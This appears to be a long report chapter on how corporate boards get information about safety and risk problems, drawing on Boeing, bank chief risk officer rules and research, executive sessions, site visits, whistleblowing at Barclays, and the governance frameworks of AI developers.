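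Sorting warnings can help directors more than adding to them. Suppose directors hear 60 warnings a year, one of which concerns the flaw that will cause the next accident, and they have time to pursue ten. If they choose at random, they have a one in six chance of picking that warning. Another 60 warnings about other problems would cut the chance to one in twelve.

Now suppose the reports also mark every problem that remains after at least two attempts to fix it. Say the dangerous flaw has an 80% chance of being marked, and each of the other 59 has a 15% chance, so about nine of the others will be marked. If the directors pursue the roughly ten marked warnings, they have about an 80% chance of finding the dangerous flaw, for the same amount of work.

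Boeing had the information to sort the FAA's letters and notices by subject and count how many times the agency had raised each one. If directors had asked for such a list, the removals process might well have stood out after so many years of trouble, even to directors who did not know what a door plug was. This is easier to see in hindsight, and other subjects might have ranked higher. Boeing would still have had to fix an instruction that it had already failed to fix several times.

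On 8 December 2023, four weeks before the blowout, the board had another chance to ask about safety problems. Managers of the commercial airplane division gave it a presentation that listed "Emergent 737-8/-9 fleet issues (potentially safety items, non-compliances)" as a key risk. The presentation did not describe the issues, according to Bleichmar Fonti & Auld, and the papers Boeing handed over contain no sign that a director asked what they were. Nothing suggests that the missing bolts were among the issues. But managers surely should have identified possible safety problems in a model that had already crashed twice.

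The board's safety committee met within a day of the plug blowing out, and some of its members planned to join an inspection of the Renton factory, which took place on 18 January. Management began giving the committee the six measures that previously only the chief executive had seen, with a red limit for rework. Boeing also stationed a team at Spirit's factory, which cut the faults in Spirit's work by about 80%, according to the complaint. At the commercial airplane division, Boeing raised the share of annual bonuses that depended on operational performance, including safety and quality, from 25% to 60%.

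Directors still have to interpret clearer measures. In June 2024 the head of the division told the board that employees had reported 232 instances of traveled work (work done out of sequence) so far that year, compared with 156 in 2023. The directors could not tell from the number alone whether more work was out of sequence or more people were willing to report it.

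## Direct reporting lines from risk and safety staff

Boeing's safety officer briefed the directors twice a year, under a system the company had largely designed itself. Large banks have less choice, because American and European rules since the financial crisis have given their chief risk officers (CROs) a direct reporting line, a formal right and duty to report to the board without going through the chief executive. Researchers have also studied how banks with strong risk officers fared. Banks are therefore the best available guide to what a direct reporting line might do for safety staff elsewhere, including at AI developers.

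### What the rules for banks require

In the United States the main rule is Regulation YY, which the Federal Reserve adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's response to the crisis. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), it requires the CRO of a bank holding company with at least $50 billion of assets to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The CRO must tell the committee about emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management, and must resolve the weaknesses promptly. The company must make the CRO's pay consistent with providing an objective assessment of risk.

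The Code of Federal Regulations requires bank holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets to have an independent risk committee whose only function is overseeing risk. The committee must receive reports from the chief risk officer (CRO) at least once a quarter. A parallel rule requires large foreign banks to have a U.S. CRO who works in the United States and reports to both a U.S. risk committee and the global CRO.

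The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, publishes guidelines that national authorities decide how to apply. Its current governance guidelines are the *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015). According to the BIS's official summary, *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, a chief risk officer (CRO) should have enough stature, independence, resources and access to the board, and the board or its risk committee should approve the CRO's appointment and dismissal. Under the principles, the board or committee should also approve the CRO's pay and budget, and the bank should publicly announce a CRO's removal.

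European Union law is binding and restricts the removal of a bank's head of risk management more than the American regulation does. The EBA, the EU's banking regulator, explains that Article 76(5) of the Capital Requirements Directive requires the risk management function to be able to report directly to the directors in their supervisory role, independently of senior management, and to warn them about particular risks. A bank cannot remove the head of the function without those directors' prior approval.

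| | Regulation YY | Basel principles | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the board | Reports directly to the risk committee | Sufficient access to the board | Direct access to the supervising directors |
| Chief executive | Also reports directly to the chief executive | Officer should be independent | Officer is an independent senior manager |
| Pay | Consistent with an objective assessment of risk | Board or risk committee approves it | Independent of the results of the businesses the officer controls |
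| Removal | The clauses on the CRO do not say who decides | Board or risk committee approves it | Supervising directors approve it beforehand |

A later revision of the EU directive covers senior risk staff themselves as well as their reporting lines. *CRD6* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes new checks on their suitability, written statements of each person's responsibilities, and penalties that can apply to them personally. The revision also stops supervisors from letting one person be both chair and chief executive, as Richard Fuld was at Lehman.

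### Why the power to dismiss matters

A reporting line allows a risk officer to speak to directors but doesn't protect the officer from retaliation for doing so. With a formal line to the board, Lehman's chief risk officer could have taken her objections to directors, but if the chief executive could still replace her the following month, she would have had good reason to soften them.

Suppose a chief risk officer would lose $3 million in future pay if the chief executive retaliated for an unwelcome report. If the chance of retaliation is 40%, the officer's expected loss from reporting is $1.2 million. If the chief executive needs the board's consent to act against the officer, and this cuts the chance to 10%, the expected loss falls to $300,000. A reporting line to the board on the organisation chart does not reduce the expected loss unless the board also has some control over the officer's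 job.

A chief executive can put pressure on a CRO less visibly through pay than through dismissal. The chief executive has to explain a dismissal to somebody, but may not have to explain a low bonus, and can give one every year. Budget cuts can have a similar effect, because a CRO with too few analysts will have little to tell the board that the business units have not already told it, even if the CRO's own pay is secure.

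Directors also have to use the powers they hold. Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee largely left it to the chief executive to judge the CRO's work, and the post was then vacant for eight months. Directors need their own opinion of a risk officer's work, which they can form only by dealing with the officer regularly, though they should not protect every officer whom management wants to replace.

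### Thirteen banks in the financial crisis

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) is the study most directly relevant to reporting lines. It uses 2006 governance data on 372 American banks, but its test of reporting lines covers only 85, because only the larger banks disclosed enough about the CRO's position. The study compares each bank's arrangements with its share return from July 2007 to December 2008 and its return on equity over 2007 and 2008, allowing for differences in size, capital and type of business.

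The average bank among the 85 lost 26% of its share value. Banks whose CRO reported to the board did better than otherwise similar banks by 24 to 33 percentage points, depending on the controls used, while those whose CRO reported to the chief executive did worse by 28 to 37 points. Return on equity showed the same pattern. Having a CRO among the top executives made no significant difference by itself. Banks with a risk committee did worse unless the committee met often. The study's main estimates imply that it had to meet more than six times a year to offset this, and the average committee met about four times.

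These very large effects rest on very few banks. Of the 85 banks, seven had a CRO who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive. If the seven beat expectations by 24 points on average, but one of them did so by 100 points because it happened to own few bad mortgages, the other six would have beaten expectations by only about 11 points. The result held in several checks, but one of those that Aebi and colleagues considered particularly strong used 24 explanatory variables for 54 banks, which leaves little data for separating the variables' effects.

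They also acknowledge that they could not rule out an unmeasured difference between the banks. They warn that a more powerful CRO may cost shareholders money in ordinary years, because rivals that take more risk will earn more until something goes wrong.

### Rank and pay

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013, had more data but did not look at reporting lines. They followed 72 listed bank holding companies, which held 78% of American banking assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they combined six facts into an index of how strong risk management was:

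- whether the company had a CRO
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average

The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7%. After adjusting for lasting differences between companies, a rise of one standard deviation in a company's index was associated with about 13% lower tail risk the next year, which would reduce the average from 4.7% to 4.1%. Without that adjustment, the reduction was about 5%. Companies with a high index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it.

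The index is a little rough. Companies disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives, so the researchers assumed that any other CRO earned slightly less than the fifth. Companies with strong risk management also seemed at first to hold fewer of the riskier mortgage securities, but the link was no longer significant once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the unusually large holdings of the biggest companies. Their figures do show that creating the post was not enough, since all the companies had a CRO by 2008, up from 40% in 1994, and several of the country's largest banks still needed rescuing that year.

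### Why the correlation may mislead

A cautious bank will probably avoid dangerous investments and also give its CRO a high rank and a reporting line to the board. Researchers would then find that banks with powerful CROs lose less in a crisis, even if the CROs changed nothing. Conversely, a bank that plans to trade more derivatives may hire a stronger CRO to prepare, and the CRO would then appear to have made the bank riskier.

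Ellul and Yerramilli looked for evidence of these explanations in the aftermath of the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks that suffered most in 1998 had not strengthened risk management more than others, as would be expected if banks adjusted their controls to their risks. This suggests that some banks have a lasting appetite for risk that affects both their investments and their treatment of risk staff. Following the same company over time controls for a lasting difference of that kind, but not for a change in attitude, such as when a new chief executive sells risky assets and promotes the CRO in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli thought that strong risk managers and changing attitudes both mattered, and that their effects were very hard to separate.

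The Dodd-Frank Act offered a better test because it forced some banks to create posts and committees they had not chosen. In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues found no evidence that these changes reduced risk. Using data from 2005 to 2018, they compared banks that had to add a CRO or a risk committee with banks that already had them, before and after the law. They also compared banks just above the size at which the law required a risk committee with banks just below it. Their own summary, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), which appeared on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports 120 estimates. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not clearly different in the rest. Chance alone would produce a few significant results among so many estimates, so the 3% is weak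 evidence that the changes reduced risk.

That result is stronger for committees than for CROs, because too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold to make the second comparison for CROs. It also provides little evidence about the effect of the reporting line itself. Regulation YY applied both to banks that already had a CRO and to banks that had to appoint one, so both groups ended up with a CRO who reported to the board's committee.

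Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, also found that banks forced to set up a committee became no safer. Banks that had chosen to have one before the law required it had lower tail risk, but their share prices were more volatile from day to day. Banks whose voluntary committees had more risk expertise had fewer bad loans and earned more for the risk they took. Perhaps committees work when directors want them, or perhaps the banks that wanted them were already different. Either possibility is a reason not to expect much from a rule that imposes a committee on an unwilling board.

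In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Pernell, Jung and Dobbin report that holdings of new and complex derivatives soared after many banks appointed chief risk officers. They argue that these officers favoured derivatives as a way to raise returns relative to risk. Pernell adds, in a University of Toronto article, that other managers may have relaxed because risk was now somebody else's job. By contrast, *Risk governance*, a study in Cranfield University's archive, links better performance to boards that set formal limits on risk. This is only an association, so a bank's general caution could also explain it.

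The studies make it plausible that a senior, well-paid CRO helps, but they leave the value of the reporting line uncertain. They measure losses and share prices, not what directors knew. Even a reporting line that works perfectly might not change a bank's risk, because directors could hear the warning and still approve the investment, as Lehman's directors might have done.

### Safety staff at AI developers

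Regulation YY does not apply to AI developers, which mostly describe their reporting arrangements in safety frameworks they write themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one such framework. Under its October 2024 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to release a model that had reached a new level of dangerous ability. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the report behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

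In April 2026 Anthropic formalised a requirement to brief the trust regularly and allowed it to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the board and the trust must also both approve any decision to go ahead with a dangerous model that relies partly on the argument that it adds little to the risk competitors' models already create. Requiring approval in this case is sensible because commercial pressure makes that argument convenient.

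The trust could be a better audience than the full board. When Chris Liddell became a director, Anthropic listed six board members, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. A safety officer who briefs that board must make any criticism of the chief executive's plans in front of him. Fortune reported that, according to Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, the trust elects a majority of the board and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The trustees therefore have some power to act if they dislike what they hear. But in its April announcement, the company promised the briefings and did not say which employee would give them or how often. If the chief executive's staff write them, the trustees will receive the same account as the directors.

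The frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 leave more of the process to people below the board. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence about a model and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or someone the chief executive has chosen. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review and reverse the resulting decision, and can ask management for reports. At Google DeepMind, internal councils review the plan for a model that has reached a warning threshold.

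The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the rules for banks. It is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories assign oversight of the most serious risks to a committee of the board or another independent body. An executive who is not responsible for research or products, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work on those risks. A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar role, gives the directors assurance that the work is adequate.

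| Document | Who reports | Who receives the report | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's April 2026 changes | The company | Long-Term Benefit Trust | "Regular", with no interval in the announcement |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate; the board committee can ask for reports | When a model needs a decision, or on request |
| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 | Staff responsible for the model's response plan | Internal councils | When a model reaches a warning threshold |
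| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Head of internal audit or equivalent | Supervising directors or another independent body | No fixed interval for this report |

At banks with $100 billion of assets, a named officer must report to the directors every quarter, whether or not anyone asks. A right to request reports is much weaker than this duty, because directors have to know when to use that right.

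These are all commitments, and there is little evidence that anyone has used them to stop or change anything. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. There are reasonable grounds for confidentiality, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the committee would object if it had cause to. Companies can also rewrite their own frameworks, whereas a bank that dislikes Regulation YY has to persuade the Federal Reserve to amend it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, ten weeks after version 3.2 introduced the briefings, though those changes may all be improvements.

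### The case for internal audit

Jonas Schuett of GovAI argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, first circulated in 2023, that companies developing frontier AI should have internal auditors who report to the board. In the standard model, the staff who build a product are the first line of defence against its risks, risk and safety specialists are the second, and internal audit is the third.

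Schuett argues that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning and remain undetected, and that a developer may be unable to prevent harm once others have the model. These risks are hard to assess, and in his view developers did not seem to follow the established practices for governing them. He argues that an audit team could find safety procedures that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and act as a contact for whistleblowers.

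The proposal suits directors who cannot evaluate a model themselves. An auditor can compare a list of releases with a list of approvals without understanding how a language model works, and this comparison might have settled some of the dispute over OpenAI's safety reviews. The auditor could also check whether staff ran the planned tests on the final version of a model, and whether the results in the board paper match the test records.

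An audit of this kind can confirm that a company followed its procedure without showing that the procedure detects danger. Schuett concedes that audits slow a company down, that senior management can capture them, and that their value depends on whether the auditors can recognise poor practice. Silicon Valley Bank's auditors overlooked its risk department, and Credit Suisse's audit of limit breaches went unheeded and did not prevent the Archegos loss.

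### Divided loyalty, silence and interference

Critics of direct lines point out that a CRO with two bosses, as Regulation YY requires, may serve neither well. The CRO needs the chief executive's trust to be included in decisions early enough to affect them, but also needs enough distance to tell the board when a decision is wrong. A CRO who has helped to shape a deal will find it awkward to warn directors about it. According to *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, CROs saw themselves as partners of the business but differed over what that meant. Some wanted an influential voice in important decisions, while others wanted to build measures of risk into the way the bank judged performance.

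But an officer who reports only to the chief executive has the same conflict and no protected way to resolve it in the board's favour. Companies can reduce the conflict by having the CRO advise on decisions while internal audit, which takes no part in them, checks the results. Smaller companies may not be able to afford both.

A direct line to the board may also lead executives to tell risk staff less. Like the chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's model, a trader or research director may withhold information if anything said to the CRO will reach the directors. This danger is smaller where the CRO's staff can see positions, limits and test results for themselves instead of depending on what executives tell them. A company that creates a direct line should therefore also give risk staff a right to the underlying data.

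Stulz and colleagues found little sign of such silence in 2017 interviews with 19 risk committee chairs at American financial companies, 14 of them at banks. All 18 who said whom they mainly dealt with named the CRO. Most spoke with the CRO by telephone as well as in person, and none described a chief executive who had obstructed them. One said that as the relationship improves, surprises "end up being communicated early". This is useful evidence that directors and CROs use the reporting line, but people who agree to be interviewed about their committees probably run better ones than most. The chairs could also report only on the information they had received.

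The same interviews are relevant to the fear that directors will start to manage the company. On a scale from 1 to 5, the chairs rated the difficulty of staying out of management's role at 1.25 on average. They rated how often they disagreed with management over risk policy at 1.7, where 1 meant never. Disagreement may have been rare because the CRO prepared well, or because the committees seldom challenged anyone. Regulation seems to have been the greater burden, since the chairs estimated that their committees spent over half their meeting time on it.

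For some decisions, direct reporting lines are meant to draw directors in. Boards already approve large acquisitions without being accused of running the company, and releasing a model that its own developers consider dangerous is at least as serious. To make such a decision itself, a board needs to hear from the staff who tested the model as well as the executive who wants to release it.

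## Meetings without executives and direct contact with staff

A risk officer who reports to the board may still have to speak in front of the chief executive. Supervisors criticised Silicon Valley Bank, for example, for the lack of private sessions between its board and its chief risk officer. Boards can get information without executives in the room in three ways.

| Practice | Who takes part | What directors can learn |
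|---|---|---|
| Executive session of the board | Outside directors only | Whether colleagues share their doubts about what executives have told them |
| Private session with an officer | A committee and one head of risk, safety or audit | What the officer would not say, or could not get into the board paper, with executives involved |
| Contact with staff | Directors and employees below executive level, often on a site visit | How people actually do the work, and problems that no officer has heard of |

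Directors who meet alone can pool only what they already know. That helps when several of them have a small doubt that none would raise in front of the chief executive. But they will not find out about a failed test this way unless one of them has already heard of it.

### What the rules require

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) began work on new governance rules in June 2002, according to FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final NYSE Corporate Governance Listing Standards*, six months after Enron went bankrupt. It filed them with the SEC that August. The rules were meant to help restore investor confidence, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2003). The SEC approved the final version on 4 November 2003, and most listed companies had to comply within a year.

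NYSE (2003) requires directors who are not company officers to hold regular sessions without management. This group can include people who are not independent, such as a recently retired chief executive, so companies with such directors should also hold a session for independent directors alone at least once a year. The rules do not define "regular". *Executive Sessions* (2024), a guide from the National Association of Corporate Directors, puts the minimum at one session a year for companies on the NYSE and two for those on Nasdaq. NYSE (2026) exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from several of its independence rules, but not from the requirement to hold sessions without management.

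The audit committee must also meet periodically and separately with management, the internal auditors and the external auditors. The NYSE explains that separate sessions may bring out more problems than joint ones. The committee must regularly review with the external auditor any difficulties in the audit, including limits on its scope, refusals to provide information, and serious disagreements with management.

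The separate sessions mainly let directors discuss accounts and controls in private. The rules do not require a private session with a head of safety, engineering or risk, so a manufacturer can comply fully even if its directors have never met privately with its head of safety. Boeing was listed on the exchange throughout the years when its directors heard nothing about MCAS.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance* (2026), which restates its guidelines for banks, goes further and says a chief risk officer should be able to meet the board or its risk committee without executive directors present. It also says internal auditors should have direct access to the board or its audit committee, and their reports should reach it without interference from management. These guidelines cover the right people, but an officer who is able to have a private meeting may still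 have to ask for one.

### Why a standing session is different

Asking for a private meeting can reveal distrust. NYSE gives this as one reason for scheduling sessions regularly, which prevents a "negative inference" when directors hold one. As a rough illustration, suppose directors have a serious worry about management at one board meeting in ten. They always call a private session when they are worried, and they call one at 5% of other meetings for something routine such as pay. They would then meet privately at 14.5% of meetings (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) and be worried at 69% of those (0.10 / 0.145), so a chief executive who sees them stay behind would have good reason to suspect trouble.

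If the directors meet privately every time, the chance that any one session reflects a serious worry is only 10%, which is what the chief executive would have assumed anyway. Routine meetings protect officers in the same way. When a committee sees the heads of safety, audit and compliance alone every quarter, a meeting with the head of safety doesn't signal a problem. Arthur Collins had no such protection when he proposed that Boeing's board discuss quality after the two crashes.

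Even in a fixed slot, the length of a private session can still send a signal. Rock, in *Executive sessions and CEO anxiety*, quotes a chief executive who judged how much trouble he was in by how long the directors talked. Five minutes was fine, but 45 made him "really nervous". A board can fix the session's length as well as its date, and use all the time. Many directors would rather leave than stay for a private session after a long day, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes in Bank Director's *9 Ways to Do Executive Sessions Right*. Holding the session first would avoid that.

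Most boards seem to hold sessions without management more often than the rules require, but the available figures are poor. *Survey Results*, a poll apparently from 2006 on a website for company lawyers, found that 50 of 80 boards held such a session after every board meeting and 10 held one before every meeting. Of 81 audit committees, 56 held one at every committee meeting. The poll did not cover what directors discussed in these sessions.

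Researchers had studied few of the practices in these reforms before they became compulsory. No study appears to have tested whether executive sessions, or private sessions with a risk or safety officer, change what directors know about technical risk. The case for these sessions therefore rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

### A private session with a head of safety

Suppose a company makes driving software for lorries and plans to release a new version in March. According to the board paper, testing is on schedule and no known problem prevents the release. In February the board's safety committee spends its usual half hour alone with the head of safety. If a director asks whether she is comfortable with the release, her yes could mean almost anything. The questions below call for facts instead, and are shown with fictional answers.

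| Question | Her answer | What the committee can do |
|---|---|---|
| Which of your recommendations has somebody overruled since we last met? | She asked for 400 hours of testing at night in heavy rain, and the head of product cut it to 100 | Ask for the recommendation and the decision in writing |
| What did your draft of the board paper include that ours does not? | A chart showing that in heavy rain the software missed three of 50 stopped vehicles | Ask for all the test results, sorted by weather |
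| What evidence would justify stopping the release? | Six or more misses in another 200 trials in heavy rain | Get executives to agree to that threshold before the trials begin |
| What have you asked for and not received? | Two customers' reports of near misses | Set a date for delivery |
| Who here thinks you are wrong? | The head of testing, who blames a dirty sensor | Hear from the head of testing as well |

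The missing chart is important because, if the software missed only 1% of stopped vehicles, three or more misses in 50 trials would happen only about 1.4% of the time. Directors do not need to do this calculation themselves, but they can ask someone to do it once they know about the chart.

The threshold of six misses balances the risk of failing good software against the risk of passing bad software. Software that misses 1% of stopped vehicles would reach the threshold and fail about 2% of the time, while software that misses 6% would stay below it and pass about 2% of the time. Agreeing on the number in February matters because executives will find it easier to explain away a bad result in March, when customers are waiting. Silicon Valley Bank's managers, for example, changed the assumptions in their liquidity test after the bank had failed it.

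Even if the head of safety answered "none" or "nothing" to every question, her answers would be more useful than "yes, I'm comfortable", because directors could later check them against her emails and drafts. If she gave the same answers for two years, directors might ask whether she ever challenges anyone.

### What can go wrong afterwards

The committee now has to act on what the head of safety told it without exposing her. If the chair tells the chief executive that directors are worried about tests in the rain, he will know where they heard it. Business Law Today's *10 Tips for Executive Sessions* advises the lead director to pass on general themes, decisions and actions, but not individual directors' comments. That works for a discussion among eight directors, but less well for a meeting with one officer, because the theme alone may identify her.

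The committee can make its source less obvious by asking for results in all weather conditions, not just the chart. Putting the same questions to the heads of testing and engineering also helps, and it gives the committee a second account. The chief executive may still guess who the source was, and an officer who expects this will probably give bland answers unless the board has a real say over her job and pay.

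Private sessions can also go unrecorded. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision expects bank boards to keep records of their deliberations, such as minutes that include dissenting opinions, and their committees to keep records too. Company lawyers often prefer brief minutes because shareholders may later obtain them and sue, as Boeing's did. But without any record, a committee that asked for near-miss reports may forget to check whether they arrived. A short note of the issue, the person responsible and the deadline would be enough, and the next session can start by reviewing it.

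Even a candid officer may not know about a problem, as Credit Suisse's group CRO apparently did not know about Archegos. The credit analyst who distrusted the business's risk team was several levels below the CRO.

### Site visits and conversations with staff

Directors can sometimes learn from staff by visiting them. The Australian Institute of Company Directors advises that visits can reveal major issues missing from regular board reports. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to publish guidelines that address directors' access to management, but it leaves the terms to each company and does not mention access to other staff.

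Chinese listed companies must disclose their independent directors' site visits, which makes the practice easier to study. *Do corporate site visits affect the informational role of independent directors?* (Cao, Wang and Lee, 2024) found that directors who made visits acquired more company-specific information, and passed more of it to the market, than directors who did not. The difference was larger at companies with complex information and for directors who had known less than insiders. This is consistent with visits narrowing the information gap, but diligent directors may both visit more and read their board papers more carefully. The finding also concerns information that moves share prices, which is different from information about hazards.

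The best experiment on direct contact with staff studied hospital executives rather than directors. Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, recruited 92 American hospitals at random and randomly chose 24 of them for an 18-month programme. Chief executives and other senior managers watched staff at work for 30 minutes to two hours, held open meetings about safety, and decided with staff which problems to tackle. Before and after the programme, nurses rated on a five-point scale whether quality and safety were improving.

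The programme lowered units' ratings by 0.17 points relative to those of similar units at hospitals without it. The average unit had identified 19 problems and acted on 11. Units did better when a senior manager took responsibility for ensuring that problems were resolved, and when more of the problems they solved were easy ones, though that second result comes from only 24 units. Tucker and Singer conclude that the executives' presence did not help unless it led to action.

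The study measured nurses' opinions because the hospitals would not share data on safety incidents. The visits may have made nurses notice more problems without making care less safe. Several hospitals also dropped out. Still, a broader review reached a similar conclusion. Relias Media's *Popularity of safety walks surges*, which quotes Singer, a co-author of the review, reports that the most rigorous studies of such visits found little or no improvement. Results were better where managers followed up and staff felt able to speak. Directors should take follow-up seriously, because they cannot fix a ward or a production line themselves and may not return for a year.

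Visitors can also look at the wrong hazards. Hopkins recounts in *Management Walk-Arounds* (2011) that four senior managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, flew to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. About seven hours later, while they were still touring, the well blew out. There had been several signs that oil and gas were forcing their way up. Hopkins argues that the visitors, despite good intentions, treated safety as a matter of slips, trips and falls rather than hazards that could destroy the rig. Boeing's board papers had the same bias when they reported factory injuries under the heading of safety.

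Management can stage a visit without lying, by choosing the day, the route and the people. Suppose one worker in ten knows about a dangerous shortcut and would mention it if asked in private. A director who talks to ten workers chosen at random has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of hearing about it. If a manager picks ten who do not know, the chance is zero. Directors can reduce management's control over what they see by choosing the site and shift, and by talking to staff without supervisors present. They can also pick one item from the last board paper and ask the people doing the work to show them its current state. A tour of an assembly line would not have revealed that Boeing's MCAS relied on one sensor, although Boeing's lawyers cited factory visits as evidence of oversight.

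### The objection that contact undermines executives

Executives often dislike these practices because they can make the company harder to run. An employee who loses an argument with a manager may take it to a director, and a director's casual remark can sound like an order. Managers may then hesitate to make unpopular decisions. According to Cooley GO, a law firm's website for start-ups, even directors-only meetings can cause tension with the excluded executives.

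This is a good argument against directors giving instructions or settling staff disputes, but a weak one against their asking questions, because a board that can hear only what the chief executive approves cannot supervise the chief executive. The hospital experiment also suggests that contact with staff works best when senior managers are responsible for the follow-up, which leaves their authority intact. NACD advises boards to tell the chief executive about significant outcomes of executive sessions, and most concerns about a product can go back to management that way.

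Concerns about the chief executive's honesty are harder to handle, because telling him early may expose the people who raised them. But keeping him out for too long also causes problems, as OpenAI's directors found when they relied on private talks with two senior executives and left much of what they heard untested. A board can agree on terms for contact with staff before a dispute arises. Directors could ask any employee about anything but could not give orders, and the chief executive would learn which sites they visited but not who told them what. If an employee made a serious allegation, a committee would check it with the others involved and hear the accused executive's answer before the board decided what to do.

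## Whistleblower channels that reach the board

Employees can write to directors they have never met, and American law requires listed companies to provide a channel for complaints about accounting, accounting controls and auditing. Section 301 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* makes the audit committee set up the procedures, which must let employees raise concerns about accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. The committee consists entirely of independent directors, so the channel formally belongs to people outside management.

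The Sarbanes-Oxley Act leaves most details of the complaint procedure to companies. They choose which people or departments run it, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Whistleblower Provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, so a company lawyer may be the first to open a complaint meant for the audit committee. *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2005) notes that neither the Act nor the rules explain what the committee must do with a complaint.

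The restriction to accounting complaints is a bigger problem for technical risk. Suppose two employees of a company that makes car brakes call its hotline in the same week. One reports that the company recorded a sale before delivering the goods, and the other reports that a brake sensor fails in the cold. The first complaint falls under the audit committee's procedures. Management decides where the second goes, perhaps to the head of the department that designed the sensor, or to an internal body with no link to the directors, like Boeing's Safety Review Board. A faulty sensor becomes an accounting matter once the company has to set money aside for a recall, but by then the fault may have hurt people.

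The Act's ban on retaliation is similarly limited, covering reports of fraud and securities violations but not of dangerous products. Separate federal laws protect people from dismissal for reporting safety problems in some industries, including aviation and car manufacturing, but their complaints may still not reach a director.

### Barclays and the search for a letter writer

In June 2016 a director of the British bank Barclays received an anonymous letter criticising the bank's recruitment of a senior employee. It also criticised James Staley, the chief executive, for how he had handled concerns about that person at a previous employer. The writer signed as "John Q. Public" and claimed to be a shareholder. A second letter, apparently from a group of employees, reached the New York office three days later.

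The complaint had therefore started with a director, as a whistleblower would want. The bank also had a specialist whistleblowing team in its compliance department. The *Final Notice* (2018) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, describes what happened next.

| Date in 2016 | What Staley did | What the compliance department did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June | Had not yet seen the first letter | Received it from the director and treated it as a whistleblowing case |
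| 23 June | Read it, told the board that he was confident in the hire, and emailed a copy to a friend outside the bank | Continued its case |
| 28–29 June | Asked security staff to identify the author, then accepted colleagues' advice to stop | Told security staff that tracing the author was unacceptable |
| 8 July | Asked for an update and wrongly concluded that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing | Told him that the allegations about recruitment looked unsubstantiated, and that it would not try to identify the author |
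| 11 July | Told security staff that he had clearance to resume the search | Heard nothing from him about the search |
| 3 August | Learned that the search had failed | Continued its case, and found the allegations unsubstantiated by mid-September |

During the search, contacts in the United States found out when and where someone had bought the postage and how much it cost, and security staff tried to get video of the purchase. The directors learned of this only in early 2017, when they ordered an investigation and informed the regulators.

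The PRA fined Staley £321,230, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined him another £321,200 in its *Final Notice* (2018). The FCA said the fines would have totalled £917,800 without a discount for settling early. The PRA found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence because he "allowed his own interest in the complaint to override his objectivity". It accepted that he had misunderstood the call on 8 July, and made no finding on whether the allegations about the employee were true.

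Staley thought the letter was malicious and came from outside the bank, and the whistleblowing policy covered only employees. But the policy let the bank identify an anonymous employee only if the whistleblowing team had found the report both false and malicious. Almost anyone criticised in a complaint will be tempted to think it malicious, which is a good reason to leave that judgement to somebody else. The case for protecting the author holds despite the eventual finding in the bank's favour, because nobody could have known the result in June.

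The bank also made it easy for him to get involved. Two colleagues asked him to address the board about the letter, so the directors heard about the complaint from a man it criticised before anyone had investigated it. On 5 July he received a routine monthly report that summarised both cases. A company that wants to keep executives away from complaints about them therefore has to check who receives its routine reports as well as who investigates. It could also forbid security staff to trace anyone without the whistleblowing team's written consent, and require them to report any tracing request to a director.

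The regulators adopted a version of this last idea. The Bank of England announced that Barclays would have to report to them every year until the end of 2020 on whistleblowing cases against its senior managers and on any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The people who oversaw whistleblowing at Barclays had to vouch personally for its systems.

### Why few reports may mean silence

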